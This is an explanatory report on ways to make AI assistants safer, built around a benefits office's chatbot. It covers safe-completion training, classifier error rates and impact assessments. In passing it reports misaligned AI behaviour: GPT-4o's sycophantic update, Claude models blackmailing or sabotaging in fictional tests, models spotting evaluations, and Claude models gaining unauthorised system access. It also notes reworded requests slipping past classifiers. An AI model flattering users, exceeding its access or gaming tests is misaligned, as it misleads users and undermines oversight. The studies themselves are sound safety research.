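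OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. This training method evaluates the model's answer instead of the user's request. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores helpfulness and another scores safety, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. An answer can score as helpful by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's underlying needs another way.

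Suppose a claimant asks how the office detects unreported income. The claimant may be planning fraud or may fear having made an honest mistake. With invented scores, the reward might work out as follows.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed guide to evading the checks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General account of the checks and how to correct a mistake | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

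Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about equally safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored over one point higher than the other model's on a four-point helpfulness scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a flat refusal 1 and a refusal with some safety education 2. On plainly harmless prompts, where over-refusal does harm, the gain was significant but small.

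Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, reached a similar verdict on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 percent. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. The safe-completion model failed slightly more often on malicious requests about illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues think those failures were mostly less severe. OpenAI designed all of these tests, so an outside replication would be valuable.

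### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues found it in five leading assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They also examined Anthropic's preference data and found that human raters sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a truthful one, and that reward models trained on the raters' choices sometimes scored such answers higher. RLHF then trains the language model to earn those higher scores by agreeing with users. A claimant who writes "I assume my cash tips don't count as income" may be told yes, regardless of the rules.

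The best-documented case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company trains its models with many reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

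A hypothetical example shows how that can happen, since OpenAI has not published the weights it gave each signal. Say the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90 percent of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.54. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. Only the weights differ between the two cases, and the user ratings are still useful for catching answers that went wrong.

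Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, as one would expect of a model that flatters people. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm without changing the model's weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, a slower fix that took about 24 hours. The episode complicates the argument from reach, because a training mistake also spreads to everyone who uses the model.

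In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with hallucination, deception or personality block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers take part in an early testing phase.

Training can reduce sycophancy once somebody measures it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise post-training methods against ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The best methods also worked on a benchmark not used in training, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced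 researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, the agents relied on public benchmarks to check whether a fix had worked, and in April 2025 OpenAI's release process had no such test for sycophancy.

### How far good behaviour carries over

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so the case for training depends on whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three sets of fictional dilemmas, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

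| Extra training | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning added | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first set of near-copies had a surprisingly modest effect, given that all of its roughly 10,000 examples showed an assistant turning down the unethical option. For the next set, the researchers instructed the model that wrote the examples to consider things like honesty and human oversight, then removed that instruction before training. In the resulting examples, the assistant turned down the same temptations but also explained why, and the rate fell to about 3 percent.

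The advice dataset was far more efficient, although it contained no AI facing a temptation. In its examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant helped the user think it through. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19 percent.

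They then ran an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure. Training on near-copies of the test made the test less useful for detecting misbehaviour but did not improve the audit results. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on near-copies. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

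Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one experiment this reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although few of the stories resembled the test. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. They don't fully understand why these methods work, and they developed them only on Anthropic's models.

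OpenAI got a less encouraging result from a similar idea. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) had found that a small model with 6.9 billion parameters behaved better if its pretraining data included extra documents about well-behaved AIs, and worse if the extra documents were about badly behaved ones. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeated the test on a model similar to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs acting well and another on the same number about AIs acting badly, then gave both the usual training in reasoning.

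The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. They mostly scored alike on more realistic chats, and neither was clearly better than a copy trained without such documents on tasks with software tools. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about failures of either kind may make those failures easier for a model to recognise later.

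This does not directly contradict Kutasov and colleagues, because OpenAI used fictional scenarios without a constitution to explain them and left out all other safety training to isolate the effect. Still, stories about good AIs are evidently not enough in every setting. Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update was written in December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*.

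Later events support that caution. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards during tests, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described the last two faults in earlier models, and its training had not removed them.

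Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make it misbehave in unrelated ways. His leading explanation is that the training sometimes changes the model's idea of what character it is playing. If that is right, it would also help explain why training on advice about other people's dilemmas improved Claude's own conduct, since the examples may have taught it what sort of character it was.

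Test results may also overstate how well the training works. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave well partly because it recognises a test. Kutasov and colleagues reduced this problem by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the scenario couldn't have been in their pretraining data. The models might still treat the situation as a likely test.

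Most of this evidence concerns blackmail, sabotage and deception, so it gives little reason to assume that the same training prevents false statements, abuse and stereotypes equally well. Makers can train a model to abstain when it is unsure, but the model must be able to estimate, to some degree, whether its answers are right, and good character doesn't supply that ability. The benefits office also couldn't infer from a low blackmail rate whether claimants who write in Haitian Creole get complete lists of documents. It would have to test that itself and, if the answers were poor, correct them with grounding, filters or human review.

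## The case for safeguards around the model

A benefits office that buys access to a model can't retrain it from scratch, but it controls almost everything else about its assistant. People who hold the third view think most protection belongs in these parts around the model, because the same output can be harmless in one product and harmful in another. An invented income limit does no damage in a novelist's writing tool, but a family could lose its food aid if the office's assistant produced it. A tool that helps lawyers document harassment has to reproduce threats word for word, while a reading app for children should never produce one. The maker sells the same model to all these builders and doesn't know which one a request comes from.

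The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that defences against misuse should sit mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output. They point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email that mentions a deadline and asks the reader to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees, so the only way for a model to reliably refuse to write phishing emails is to refuse to write any emails. Defences outside the model, in this case, are email scanners and lists of malicious addresses. Similarly, someone running a disinformation campaign could ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

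Their essay mainly concerns misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to bias and toxicity. They also make an exception for content harmful in any setting, such as images of child sexual abuse. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor do see some use in training models to behave well, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Missing context is a problem for factual error too, because a model can't distinguish a caseworker who will check its answer from a claimant who will act on it.

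### Microsoft's four layers

Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* sorts safeguards into four layers. At the model layer, the builder chooses a model and learns what its maker did to make it safer. The safety system consists of filters that the platform runs on messages and answers. The application layer covers the builder's instructions to the model and the design of the interface. Positioning is what the builder tells users about the product's abilities and limits. Microsoft's *Infuse responsible AI tools and practices in your LLMOps*, which gives an earlier version of these layers, notes that the first two usually come with the platform, so the benefits office is left to work mostly on the other two.

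Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes the layers of safeguards the company applied to its image generator, MAI-Image-1. After filtering the training data, the team tested the model without any other safeguards, and it produced some harmful images. The team then added classifiers for requests and for finished pictures, looked at what still got through, and added more detectors. A final review found that a request for people jumping on a trampoline could produce images of children even though the request didn't mention them. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. For the next version, Microsoft added stricter filtering of images involving children when it offered the model to outside developers, and further checks when it put the model into Bing Image Creator. The report gives no figures for what each layer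 caught, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

### One question, layer by layer

Suppose a claimant types, "picked up extra shifts, will they cut my stamps?" The model receives the question along with instructions that the office wrote to accompany every message. In Microsoft's sample wording, the model must search the supplied documents whenever a user wants information, even if it already "knows" the answer, and must not change dates or speculate about the user's gender or ancestry. Models usually follow such instructions, but not always.

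Next, software searches the office's manuals for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* describes a live product of this kind, the Portuguese government's assistant (2026), which draws on web pages covering more than 2,300 public services. In *Why AI sometimes gets it wrong* (2024), Sarah Bird, Microsoft's chief product officer for responsible AI, explained the reasoning to Ho: "We think data should be the source of the answer".

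The search can fail before the model writes anything. This claimant wrote "stamps" and "cut", while the manual probably discusses SNAP households and changes in earned income. *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* (2026) compared benefits questions that asked for the same information in different registers. It found a large gap in retrieval between registers, whether the search relied on matching words, numerical representations of meaning or a graph of linked facts. The office could have the model restate each question in official terms before searching, but it would then have to check that the restatement had not changed the question.

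An input classifier also scores the message. Microsoft's filters cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade each as safe, low, medium or high. The builder chooses the severity at which the filter acts and whether it blocks the message or only labels it. The "low" setting flags the most content, although Microsoft's table calls it "least restrictive", so a builder should test it. The question about shifts should pass easily. For a claimant who pastes in a threat from a former partner, a label that alerts a caseworker would be much better than a block.

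The model then drafts an answer, but it doesn't have to work out eligibility itself. In *PeerCoPilot* (2025), an assistant for behavioural health organisations, GPT-4 extracts details such as age, monthly income and savings, and fixed formulas then check whether the person is likely to qualify. The developers translated these formulas by hand from government websites, and someone has to edit them when a rule changes. The model can still extract the wrong income, but staff can see the number and correct it.

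An output classifier checks the draft for the same kinds of content as the input classifier. It would catch an insult but probably miss a polite sentence containing the wrong deadline, which is the more likely failure.

### Checking the answer against its sources

A groundedness checker tests whether the supplied documents support an answer. It splits the answer into claims, compares each claim with the retrieved passages, and labels it. The example below uses invented rules to show what the results for the claimant's question might look like.

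| Claim in the draft | What the manual contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay from extra shifts counts as income | Wages are earned income | Supported |
| You have 30 days to report the change | Households have 10 days | Contradicted |
| Your food aid can't change before your next review | Nothing on this point | Unsupported |

The product can now block the whole answer or repair it. Repair works well for the second claim, because the manual contains the right number. The product has nothing to base a rewrite of the third claim on, so it should delete that claim or pass the question to a caseworker.

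Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a commercial tool that uses a language model trained to compare answers with documents. The tool marks the segments that the documents don't support, because most ungrounded answers also contain grounded material, according to Microsoft's *Enhance the reliability of your generative AI with new hallucination correction capability*. A fast mode returns only a verdict, and a slower one explains it. In one of the company's examples, a draft gives an interest rate of 5 percent, the source gives 4.5 percent "as of July 2024", and the tool changes the answer to 4.5 percent.

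That example also shows the method's main weakness, which is that the sources it checks answers against can be out of date. If the rate has risen since July 2024, the tool may have replaced a correct answer with an outdated one. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reports that Microsoft doesn't guarantee perfect accuracy. Products that use retrieval still make errors.

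### What the claimant and the staff see

Finally, the design of the page affects what the claimant does with the answer. Microsoft's *Types of AI harm* prescribes a standard disclaimer ("AI-generated content may be incorrect. Check for accuracy."), visible sources, and some friction before the user acts. The office could link the 10-day deadline to the page of the manual that sets it, and ask her to confirm her income before she submits a form. In Microsoft's scoring, a design that gets a 0 or 1 for preventing overreliance fails, whatever its overall score. The disclaimer is probably the weakest of these measures, because a claimant who could easily check the rule would need the assistant less.

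The page should also let her report a problem under a specific heading, such as an answer that wasn't factual. Staff can then look up her logged question, the retrieved passages, the classifier scores and the answer to find out whether the search or the model failed. Logs can have gaps, however. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving a record in the main audit log. Microsoft reports that a second logging system had captured the activity. The company analysed more than 90 million security logs and found no evidence of harm to customers.

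The final safeguard is human review. In Microsoft's human resources department, Copilot drafts replies to employees' questions, including ones about benefits, and an adviser reviews and finalises each reply. The department reports handling 20 percent more cases but doesn't say how many errors its advisers caught. A public benefits assistant would lose much of its speed if staff reviewed every reply, so the office running it has to decide which conversations they will read. It will probably use classifiers to select them.

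### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the assistant receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It therefore flags 950 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9 percent of its flags are correct. The share is this low, even though the classifier is fairly accurate, because harmless messages vastly outnumber harmful ones, as with the filters for training data.

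The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common harm is, which a builder seldom knows before launch.

| Share of messages that are harmful | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 1% |

If a caseworker needs a minute for each flag, reading the flagged messages in the middle row takes about 182 hours, of which 16 are spent on harmful messages. If the product instead blocks every flagged message automatically, it turns away more than ten innocent claimants for each harmful message it stops.

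Suppose a higher threshold lowers the share of harmful messages caught to 85 percent but cuts the share of harmless messages flagged to 0.1 percent. The total falls to 1,849 flags, of which 46 percent are correct, but the filter misses 150 harmful messages instead of 50. Whether this is an improvement depends on what happens to a flagged message. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) notes that more false alarms can be justified when a flag leads to phoning a customer before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call. It also suggests checking only at high-stakes moments, where harm is more common and a larger share of flags will therefore be correct. The office might use two thresholds, blocking only the messages with the highest scores and sending those in the middle range to a caseworker.

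Reviewing flagged messages does not reveal the harmful ones that the classifier missed, and reading unflagged messages at random finds few of them. In the original example, 50 of the 989,060 unflagged messages are harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would have about a one in twenty chance of containing any. Reports from claimants are a more promising way to find missed messages.

### How well current classifiers perform

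Measured error rates are often worse than those in the example. Versions of the classifier in *PGuard* (2026) intercepted an average of 3.7 to 5.1 percent of real, harmless user queries. At that rate, a million harmless messages would produce roughly 37,000 to 51,000 wrong flags. *Exstill* (2026) compared its own classifier with public models on benchmarks in six languages. On one measure of false alarms, its classifier flagged 9.8 percent of harmless items, while three of the public models flagged 17.8 to 29.2 percent. Benchmarks like these often contain deliberately difficult items, so the rates on ordinary messages may be lower.

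In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, gambling harm and bullying. A software company commissioned the study. In English, the service caught 88.6 percent of harmful cases and flagged 1.3 percent of harmless ones. If one message in a thousand were harmful, about 6 percent of its flags would be correct. It caught 95.1 percent of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6 percent of reports by third parties, such as a relative describing a scam in progress. A benefits office would presumably receive more third-party reports than messages from perpetrators. All the test messages were synthetic, and the service did worse on a small set written by a different model family.

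In Tuzhykov's Ukrainian tests, the service caught 92.6 percent of harmful messages, slightly more than in English, but flagged 4.3 percent of harmless ones. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), however, cites several benchmarks on which safeguards often worked less well outside English. Microsoft trained and tested most of its classifiers in eight languages, which do not include Haitian Creole, and its groundedness checker supports only English. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), the classifier ShieldGemma-27B flagged 6 percent of prompts asking for misinformation in English and none in Igbo. The low rate even in English suggests that a safety classifier is a poor substitute for checking facts in any language.

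Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, extracted rules from AI regulations in 13 jurisdictions, wrote requests that break those rules in 13 language settings, and tested 11 existing classifiers on them. When the requests were blunt, the classifiers caught between 1 and 94 percent. When the requests were reworded as professional or bureaucratic enquiries, nine of the 11 caught 21 percent or less. The test probably makes those nine look weaker than they are, because they used their own built-in categories, while the best classifier, which caught 72 percent, was given the relevant rule with each request. The result is still relevant to a benefits office, which receives bureaucratic enquiries.

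### Objections and replies

Each layer adds delay. Chatbots normally display words as the model produces them, but a checker needs a complete claim before it can judge it. Microsoft's *Quickstart* warns that explanations from its groundedness checker add processing time and fees. A builder can reduce the delay by running classifiers at the same time and turning on explanations only during development. For a benefits question, the remaining delay seems minor, since most claimants would rather wait two more seconds than get a wrong deadline.

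Over-blocking is more serious, because errors add up across layers. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, estimates that its layers would refuse 7.8 percent of legitimate queries if each could block on its own, and calls that rate unacceptable. For example, someone might be refused for mentioning "controlled substances" when asking about health coverage. The paper proposes that most layers add to a shared risk score instead, and that the chatbot refuse only when the total is high. This lowers the estimate to below 3 percent. Both figures are based on assumptions about each layer, not on a trial with the public. The office can limit the harm from wrongful refusals by giving every blocked claimant a phone number that a caseworker answers.

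Layering safeguards helps less when they miss the same cases, though its defenders often assume that safeguards fail independently. If three layers each miss 10 percent of harmful cases, only 0.1 percent get past all three when the misses are unrelated, but 10 percent do when the layers miss the same cases. Adding similar classifiers may achieve little even in the best case. In the results from Zhao and colleagues, two of the nine weaker classifiers each caught 21 percent of the reworded requests, so together they could catch at most 42 percent, and only if they never caught the same request. Retrieval also creates a shared weakness, because the model and the groundedness checker rely on the same passage. It makes sense to combine safeguards of different kinds, such as a classifier, a fixed formula and a caseworker who knows the current rules.

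The last objection is that these safeguards protect only people who use the product. Somebody who reaches the same model through another company's app, or downloads a model with public weights, gets none of the office's filters. Safeguards can also disappear within a single platform. On Microsoft's platform, the guardrail for an agent (a system that acts through software tools) fully replaces the underlying model's guardrail, and the groundedness check doesn't yet work for agents. If the office upgraded its assistant to an agent that could file forms, it could lose the check just as mistakes became more harmful. The agent's settings could still list the check, but it would have no effect.

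The office can reasonably answer that its first duty is to its own claimants, and that it can test its safeguards again after every upgrade. That answer doesn't help a maker worried about content that is harmful wherever it appears, and for such content even Narayanan and Kapoor want the model itself to refuse. The office also has to know what to test for. If the assistant keeps adding fraud warnings to ordinary questions about wages, every answer may pass the classifiers and match the manual while some claimants give up on applying, and the office is unlikely to find out unless it asks them.

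## The case for starting with the people affected

No filter had caught the problem with the assistant's fraud warnings, but a claimant who gave up on applying because of them could explain it in a minute. People who hold the fourth view think such cases are common. They argue that harm happens to particular people in a particular setting, so developers must first learn who those people are and how the product could hurt them. A team that skips this step may spend months on a toxicity filter while a confusing answer about overtime keeps families from getting food aid.

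Some products can also do harm when they work as intended. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Stanford researchers trained to predict sexual orientation from photos of faces. Smith and colleagues deny that faces reveal sexual orientation, and they point out that being queer is illegal in many countries. Being labelled queer could endanger someone there, whether or not the label is correct. Better data or a stricter filter would not have solved that problem, and a team that begins by choosing between technical fixes may never ask whether it should build the product.

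*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) makes a related argument from safety engineering. Engineers who dealt with hazardous materials used to examine each part of a process separately and add up the results. That works poorly when people and software interact freely, because the whole can hurt someone even when every part does its job. For example, the caption "these smell bad" is harmless next to a picture of a skunk, but next to one of a group of people it may be harassment. A filter that checked the words and the picture separately would pass both.

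### Three levels of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose evaluating an AI system at three levels, each taking in more of its context than the last. The capability level covers the model and its technical parts, including the training data and filters. The human interaction level covers what happens when people use the system, such as whether they believe a false answer and whether the system works equally well for everyone. The systemic level covers effects on institutions, the economy and the environment.

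Suppose the benefits assistant gives the right deadline for reporting extra income in 98 of 100 test questions, which is a good result for capability. The office then watches 50 claimants use the assistant and finds that 15 take "10 days" to mean working days, so they would report too late. A year after launch, the state has cut the hours of its telephone line because the assistant exists, and fewer people over 65 are enrolling. The test questions could not have revealed the misunderstanding or the drop in enrollment.

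A team can work on all three levels at once. Systemic effects are the hardest to study before release, but Weidinger and colleagues suggest using forecasts and experience with comparable technologies. The office could ask what happened to telephone lines in states that had already moved applications online.

Most published evaluations test only the first level, capability. In a survey of evaluations up to October 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) classed 85.6 percent as tests of capability, 9.1 percent as tests of human interaction and 5.3 percent as tests of systemic impact. Coverage was also narrow within a single kind of harm. Of 83 evaluations of how models represent people, 17 percent dealt with bias about gender and occupation, while characteristics such as age, religion and disability got little attention. The survey is three years old and leaves out tests that companies kept private.

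### A common list of social impacts

Solaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, start from the kinds of impact instead. They list seven that an evaluator can examine before anyone has decided what the system is for: 

- bias, stereotypes and representational harms
- cultural values and sensitive content
- unequal performance between groups
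- privacy and data protection
- financial costs
- environmental costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

Five further categories require a social context: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and the wider environment.

The two schemes fit together fairly well. The list helps an evaluator decide which effects to examine, and the three levels help decide how far to follow each one. The list also includes matters that no test of a model's answers could detect, such as content moderators' pay. By the standard of the fourth view, however, the list has an obvious weakness, because its framework came from workshops of thirty experts from industry, academia, civil society and government rather than from the people affected.

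Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, used the seven categories to examine 186 reports that makers published when they released models, and 248 sources published afterwards, mostly by outsiders. The makers' reporting was sparse, often superficial, and declining for bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly, but only makers can say with authority where their data came from or how they treat moderators. In interviews, developers said such disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the product or comply with a rule.

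### How a team finds out who is affected

An impact assessment is a structured record of whom a product might help or hurt and what the team will do about it. It usually begins with the product's purpose. Smith and colleagues suggest asking whether the task needs AI at all, whether earlier technology in the same field treated people unfairly, and which uses the team considers unacceptable. In Microsoft's template, the team then names each affected group, chooses the demographic groups to prioritise, and explains how the product might affect them. One part of the template is for systems that directly affect who gets resources, and it specifically mentions social welfare. That part is relevant to a benefits office even if its assistant only gives advice, because bad advice can cause a family to lose its food aid.

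Next, the team maps the stakeholders, meaning everyone the product affects, including people who never use it. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes two methods. In a futures wheel, the team writes the product in the middle of a page, imagines that it has become widespread, and asks what would happen next. It writes the answers in a ring around the product and asks the same question about each, until there are three rings. For the assistant, one chain might run from "fewer people phone the office" to "the office cuts its phone staff" to "people who can't type wait longer". In empathy mapping, the team picks one person and fills in what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. In the study, teams did this for someone they could relate to and someone they couldn't.

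A team can still imagine these people wrongly, so advocates want them to take part directly. The office could invite claimants to try a prototype with their own questions, ask what they would do after each answer, and later show them what it had changed. It should pay them and provide interpreters, or it will mostly hear from English speakers with free time.

*RiskLens* (2026) summarises four software tools that help developers who have run out of ideas. AHA! uses a language model to write examples of harm to different stakeholders. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories of the EU's AI Act. BLIP collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles. While a developer writes a prompt, Farsight retrieves reports of past incidents that resemble the planned product.

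### A short assessment of the benefits assistant

The office's stated purpose might be to answer eligibility questions outside office hours. The first entry in its assessment should be the alternative without AI, such as a clearer form or a longer telephone shift. If the office still wants an assistant, part of the assessment could look like this.

| People affected | What could go wrong | What to find out before launch |
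|---|---|---|
| Workers with irregular shifts | They report the wrong month's income | Whether they can apply an answer to their own payslips |
| Older claimants | They take a chat answer for an official decision | What they think they still have to do afterwards |
| Claimants who share a phone with an abusive partner | The partner reads the saved conversation | Whether the product works without saving a history |
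| Relatives and charity workers who ask for someone else | They leave out a detail about the household | Which follow-up questions the assistant needs to ask |
| Caseworkers | They spend their day correcting wrong answers | How long corrections take in a small trial |
| People who never use the assistant | The office cuts the telephone line they rely on | Who phones now, and why |

The office then has to rank these harms and decide what to do. Saved conversations may endanger only a few claimants, but the damage could be severe and the remedy is simple, so the office should turn off saved histories by default. Misreported income is probably far more common, and to reduce it the office could have the assistant ask for the dates on a payslip and send unclear cases to a caseworker. The office could also promise to keep the telephone line's current hours for the first year.

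The assessment should also name a result that would stop the launch. For instance, the office might decide in advance not to launch if more than 1 in 20 claimants in the trial would have missed a deadline after reading a correct answer. Without such a rule, a team that has already built the product will find reasons to release it.

### Whether teams find more harms

In many organisations these practices may change very little. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that wanted its staff to practise responsible AI ("RAI"). Most data scientists ignored the assessment templates. One skipped the fairness sections, and one team filled in its templates afterwards to show clients it had complied.

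Nahar and colleagues suspected that familiar stories about biased algorithms no longer held people's attention, so they used a language model to write short stories about severe and surprising harms that a developer's own product could cause. In one, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the one employee who depends on it gets trapped inside.

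They tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no strong prior commitment to responsible AI. Each participant first listed possible harms from one of their own projects, without any stories. Each then did a similar task for a different fairness goal, with either the vivid stories or plainer ones of similar length.

| | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on first task, without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
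| Average time on second task, with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| New categories of harm found in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The difference is large for such a small change, but some of it may be less impressive than it looks. A varied set of stories suggests more categories to write down, and people can take longer because they are confused as well as because they are thinking. Two months later, nine of the 25 participants the researchers had contacted replied. All six who had read vivid stories described changes to their work, such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection, while none of the other three reported a concrete change. People who had changed their work were probably more likely to reply.

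Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops with 54 participants, who assessed either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating donor kidneys. Some teams could use an AI tool for hints, related incidents and help sorting ideas. In the chatbot workshops, structured methods clearly did better than a blank page. Teams with the AI tool also produced 242 benefits, risks and remedies, compared with 163 without it, and independent raters found their risks somewhat more plausible (3.86 versus 3.56 out of 5). For the kidney system, most ratings hardly differed, perhaps because few participants knew enough about transplants to build on the suggestions. Each combination of product, method and AI use seems to have had only one workshop, so one unusually talkative group could have shifted the results.

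The teams' own ideas were more often about society and the long term, while the AI tool's ideas were mostly about what the model could get wrong. This is a reason to let people think first. Participants who used the tool on the chatbot were also less anxious afterwards and more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend. Govers and colleagues count this as an improvement, but reassurance is a doubtful measure of success for an exercise meant to find risks.

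A longer list isn't always more useful, either. In *Farsight* (2024), users listed about four more harms on average with the tool than with a standard guide, but the harms they listed were no more likely or severe. All three experiments mainly measured what developers wrote down. They don't show whether the eventual users came to less harm, which is a much harder question to answer.

### Finding harm after release

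Field studies come closer to answering the question, because researchers observe a product where people use it, such as in a hospital ward. In a benefits office, a researcher might sit beside claimants at a public computer, note where they hesitate, and phone them a month later to ask what happened to their claims. Some effects take that long to appear, and a log of the conversation with the model would not contain them.

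Incident databases cover more cases in less detail. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models to collect incidents from the news and has catalogued more than 17,000. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and holds more than 1,600 reports. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The rise could reflect more harm per user, more users or more reporting, so it doesn't show that products became more dangerous. Wrongly refused food-aid claims rarely make the news, and these databases probably miss most such harms.

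Williams and Scurrell think many incidents happen because developers test their systems as if every user were a typical adult. A trick that a security researcher recognises at once may look like ordinary conversation to a child. Older people may find it harder to judge what a system is and how far to trust it, while making important decisions about money and health. This argument rests on past cases rather than an experiment, but it gives the benefits office a good reason to include older claimants in its trial.

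Makers and builders have better information than newspapers do. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, found that makers collect some information on incidents and user feedback but generally don't share even summaries. A maker may not know what happens inside a builder's product, and privacy rules or competition may keep the builder from sharing the data. Because there is no agreed division of responsibility, each can hold the other responsible.

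### Harms reported on Reddit

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, looked for harms that people describe without being asked. The researchers, most of them at Google, collected 5.7 million posts made in 1,000 Reddit communities from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model picked out 575,000 as being about harm from AI, then summarised each one, recording details such as who was affected and how serious the poster thought the harm was.

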